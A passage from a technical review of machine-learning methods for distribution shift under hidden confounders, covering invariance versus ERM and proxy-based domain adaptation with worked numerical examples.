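Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between places. As evidence, they cite shifts in their datasets' inputs, outputs and the relationship between the two, along with a list of possible confounders from the language model GPT-4o. Neither is strong evidence, since differences in eligibility rules or record-keeping could produce the same shifts. A simpler explanation for the advantage of using all inputs is that an input caused by the output can predict it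 well and reliably, as fever predicts flu. An input that isn't a cause can also carry information about the hidden variable.

They also argue mathematically that models should learn relationships specific to each place. Their argument uses mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With *E* for the place and Ŷ for the model's prediction, they claim that under hidden confounding, if either the inputs cause the output or the output causes the inputs,

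$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi(X);Y\,|\,E) - I(\phi(X);Y\,|\,\hat Y)$$

The left side measures how informative the prediction is. The first term on the right measures how much information the features contain about the output within each place, and the last term is the part of the features' information that is missing from the prediction. If this is correct, a model should preserve the information the features contain within each place, even when that information differs between places.

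The formula is not true in general. Suppose two states have equal numbers of pupils. In one, 10% of pupils get tutoring, and only they pass an exam. In the other, 90% get tutoring, and only the rest pass. Tutoring determines the result within each state, but in the pooled data, 10% of tutored pupils and 10% of the others pass. The first term on the right is then positive, even though tutoring alone can't help predict who passes. The example still supports the practical advice, because a model that also used the state as an input would predict every result correctly.

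That advice is hard to follow in a new state, where nobody has observed the state's specific relationship. Reddy and colleagues point to a method by Prashant and colleagues that trains a separate expert model for each value of the hidden variable and combines them. The method can work in a new state if every value of the hidden variable there also occurred in training, and if some recorded variable can be used to weight the experts.

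### What invariance can still offer

Kostin and colleagues accept that ERM often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because the training places usually don't contain enough information to identify which relationships are invariant, and because an invariant relationship may predict poorly in the target place. They use causal knowledge to list candidate models, each trained on source data with a different set of inputs, and then choose among them with a few labels from the target. In the skin cancer example, the two candidates would be a model with the second symptom and one without.

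They prove when this helps for linear regression. Suppose a model has 20 inputs, and the developer wants its squared error to be within 0.01 of the lowest possible. Learning from target labels alone takes on the order of 20/0.01 = 2,000 labels. If one of the candidates is good enough, on the order of 20 are enough. The source must be large, and the distribution of inputs must not differ too much between the two places.

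The best candidate's target error must also be lower than the others' by at least about log(*M*)/*n*, where *M* is the number of candidates and *n* is the number of labels. For two candidates and 50 labels, this is 0.014, leaving out a constant that depends on the problem. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably tell which candidate is best. Ordinary validation may require a gap closer to $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.14 in this example, so Kostin and colleagues instead use a procedure that combines candidates and gradually rules out the bad ones.

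In the linear models studied, large changes in the causal process lead to large gaps. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful where places differ most, which is where ERM is most likely to fail. This is a better argument for invariance than the claim that causal inputs are always safer, but it requires labels from the target.

### Context recorded in training but not in use

Proxy methods are easiest to apply when the developer recorded the context in the training data and lacks it only at deployment. In the earlier example, reviews containing the word "unpredictable" are positive for 80% of films and 10% of cars. The developer recorded the product type in market A, but the shop in market B has only the text. A simple program can tag texts that look like film reviews. In A, it tags 90% of the film texts and 20% of the car texts.

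In B, the program tags 34% of the texts. If *q* is the share of films there, then

$$0.34 = 0.9q + 0.2(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{0.34-0.2}{0.7} = 0.2$$

The positive rate in B must therefore be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, so the shop has found the correct rate without labelling any reviews.

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive the general version. Once the shop knows how common each context is, it can correct the prediction for each text:

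$$P_B(y|x) \propto \sum_c P_A(y|x,c)\,P_A(c|x)\,\frac{P_B(c)}{P_A(c)}$$

The last factor is 0.2/0.9 for films and 0.8/0.1 for cars. A model trained in A would give a tagged text a 78% chance of being positive and an untagged one 47%. The correction lowers these to 47% and 12%. The shop doesn't need to retrain anything, and for another market it only has to measure the share of tagged texts again. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest this approach for sensitive categories that a developer may collect for training but can't use later.

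The calculation assumes that, once the product type is known, neither the tag nor the opinion depends on the market. The program must tag 90% of film texts and 20% of car texts in B too, and opinions about unpredictable films and cars must be the same there. To correct the predictions for individual texts, the shop must also assume that the tag is unrelated to the opinion among reviews of the same product type.

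If the program tagged 30% of car texts in B instead of 20%, it would tag 42% of all texts there. The shop would then estimate that 31% of the reviews are about films and 32% are positive, although the true share of positive reviews is still 24%. The shop could not detect this mistake from the unlabelled texts.

A weak tag makes the result imprecise even when the assumption holds. With 1,000 texts from B and exact rates from A, the standard error of the estimated positive rate is about 0.015, nearly as good as with 1,000 labelled reviews. But if the program tags 50% of film texts and 40% of car texts, the shop has to divide by 0.1 instead of 0.7, and the standard error rises to about 0.11.

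Every context in B must also occur in A. If B has many reviews of board games and A has none, the equation has no term for them.

### Context that nobody ever recorded

If the developer never recorded the product type, they can still calculate that 83% of texts in A are tagged, but not how that figure breaks down by product type. It could come from 90% films with the tagging rates above, or from equal numbers of films and cars with tagging rates of 100% and 66%. The developer needs more information to tell these possibilities apart.

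Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use two additional variables in the source data. One is a proxy that depends only on the hidden group. The other, which they call a concept, accounts for the whole relationship between the inputs and the output within each hidden group. In their medical example, the inputs are raw health records, the output is a disease, and the concept is a doctor's summary, such as whether an infection is present and how far it has spread. The hidden variable could be income, with the patient's region as its proxy.

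The method takes patients with the same summary and makes two tables of their inputs by region, one for all of these patients and one for only those with the disease. If all the patients belonged to one hidden group, the second table would equal the first multiplied by the disease rate. If there are several groups, each with its own disease rate, a standard matrix calculation (an eigendecomposition) recovers these rates and each group's regional pattern. The recovered groups are unlabeled, but the correction formula doesn't need labels because it sums over all the groups. After this, the new hospital needs to supply only its patients' inputs.

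The calculation works only if the hidden groups differ in their disease rates and don't outnumber the distinct values of either the inputs or the proxy. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report that their approach beat corrections for covariate shift and label shift when the shift was in a hidden group.

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid reconstructing the hidden groups. They use a bridge function, which assigns a number to each value of the proxy so that averaging those numbers gives the correct prediction in every place. Suppose a developer has labelled reviews from two markets, and no record of the product type in either:

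| Market | Texts with the tag | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 73% |
| Second source market | 55% | 45% |

The bridge needs a number *m*₁ for tagged texts and *m*₀ for untagged ones:

$$0.83m_1 + 0.17m_0 = 0.73, \qquad 0.55m_1 + 0.45m_0 = 0.45$$

The solution is *m*₁ = 0.9 and *m*₀ = −0.1. Because *m*₀ is negative, these values aren't the chances that a text is positive, and they only make sense when averaged over a market. In B, where 34% of texts have the tag, the average is 0.34 × 0.9 − 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.24, which is the correct rate. The developer got this result without learning that the hidden variable was the product type.

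Two markets were enough because there were two product types. Tsai and colleagues prove that there must be at least as many source places as hidden categories, and that the proxy must have at least that many possible values. If the hidden variable is continuous, like income, no finite number of places guarantees that the method will work, though they report that it still worked in experiments with two. Where a concept is available in both source and target, the hidden variable can be of any kind and one source is enough. In either version, the target data must include the proxy as well as the inputs.

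Real proxies are often too crude to meet these conditions. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, put values of the hidden variable in the same class when the proxy can't distinguish them. The data can still determine a single predictor for the target if the source jurisdictions mix these classes in sufficiently different proportions and differences within a class don't matter for the output.

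The last condition is easy to violate. Suppose the program tags 20% of board game texts, just as it does for cars, but "unpredictable" is positive in 80% of board game reviews. If B sold board games instead of cars, in the same proportion to films, 34% of the texts would still have the tag. The bridge would again predict a positive rate of 24%, but the true rate would be 80%. Rahiminasab and colleagues list this kind of case as one where their approach fails.

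Their method also chooses which cases to collect proxies for, and uses a few labels from the target. They tested it on five datasets, each with five sizes of shift. It had a lower error than the method of Tsai and colleagues in 23 of the 25 comparisons, but that method used no target labels. A fairer comparison is with a model that also learned from a few target labels but ignored the hidden variable, and the new method beat that model in 24 of 25 comparisons.

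On one dataset, which uses real census records from different US states, the method had only a small advantage. At the largest shift, its mean squared error was 0.132, compared with 0.150 for the method of Tsai and colleagues and 0.158 for the model with a few labels. The researchers also simulated the hidden variable (a local pressure such as the cost of living), its proxy and the output, so that the method's assumptions would hold. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method works when its assumptions are true, but it doesn't test whether they are true of US states.

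| Method | Source data | Target data | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Inputs, outputs, concept and proxy | Inputs | A limited number of hidden groups |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | Inputs, outputs, concept and proxy | Inputs, concept and proxy | The inputs and proxy reflect every relevant change in the hidden variable |
| Tsai and colleagues, with several sources | Inputs, outputs and proxy from each place | Inputs and proxy | At least as many places as hidden categories |
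| Rahiminasab and colleagues | Inputs, outputs and proxy from several places | Inputs, some proxies and a few labels | The proxy separates hidden values that affect the output differently |

All of these methods assume that the relationship between inputs and output is the same everywhere once the hidden variable is known. If people in B simply have different opinions of unpredictable films, no proxy for the product type will correct the prediction.

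### Inferring the context from a batch of inputs

The share of tagged texts among a thousand from market B reveals the mix of products there far better than one tagged text does. More generally, a model can take a summary of all the unlabelled inputs from a place as an additional input. This approach needs no labels from the new place, unlike the contextual clustering of Harries, Sammut and Horn, which looked for hidden contexts in past labelled records.

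Reddy and colleagues simulated Simpson's paradox, where the pooled line slopes the wrong way. IRM, V-REx and Group DRO made much the same error as ERM. A linear model given the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of the inputs in each place recovered the correct slope. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable reduced the error further, and a model given the hidden variable itself did best.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a household saves whatever income is left after local living costs. Living costs are $30,000 in a town where the average income is $40,000, and $50,000 in a city where it is $60,000. A household with an income of $50,000 then saves $20,000 in the town and nothing in the city. The survey doesn't record living costs, but in both places they are $10,000 below the average income. A model that receives the average income as an input can learn this relationship. In a new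 place with an average income of $50,000, it would predict that the same household saves $10,000.

This works only if the context can be inferred from the distribution of inputs. If the new place has an average income of $50,000 because its workers are well educated, but living costs are only $30,000, the household saves $20,000, and the prediction is wrong by half. In the tutoring example, the amounts of tutoring have the same distribution in states A and B, so we can't tell from any summary of them whether the right slope is 2 or −0.5.

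The model must also be trained on enough places to learn how a summary relates to the mapping, and the town and the city provide only two average incomes. Given the mean, standard deviation and several quantiles as inputs, a flexible model could memorise which summary belongs to which training place and learn nothing that applies to a new one. To check for this, a developer can leave one labelled place at a time out of training and test the model there.

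Finally, the batch has to come from a single context. If an agency combines applications from two states, the averages describe neither state. Before it could use such a model, an agency that processes applications one at a time would have to wait until it had enough from the new state, or get a survey sample of households there.
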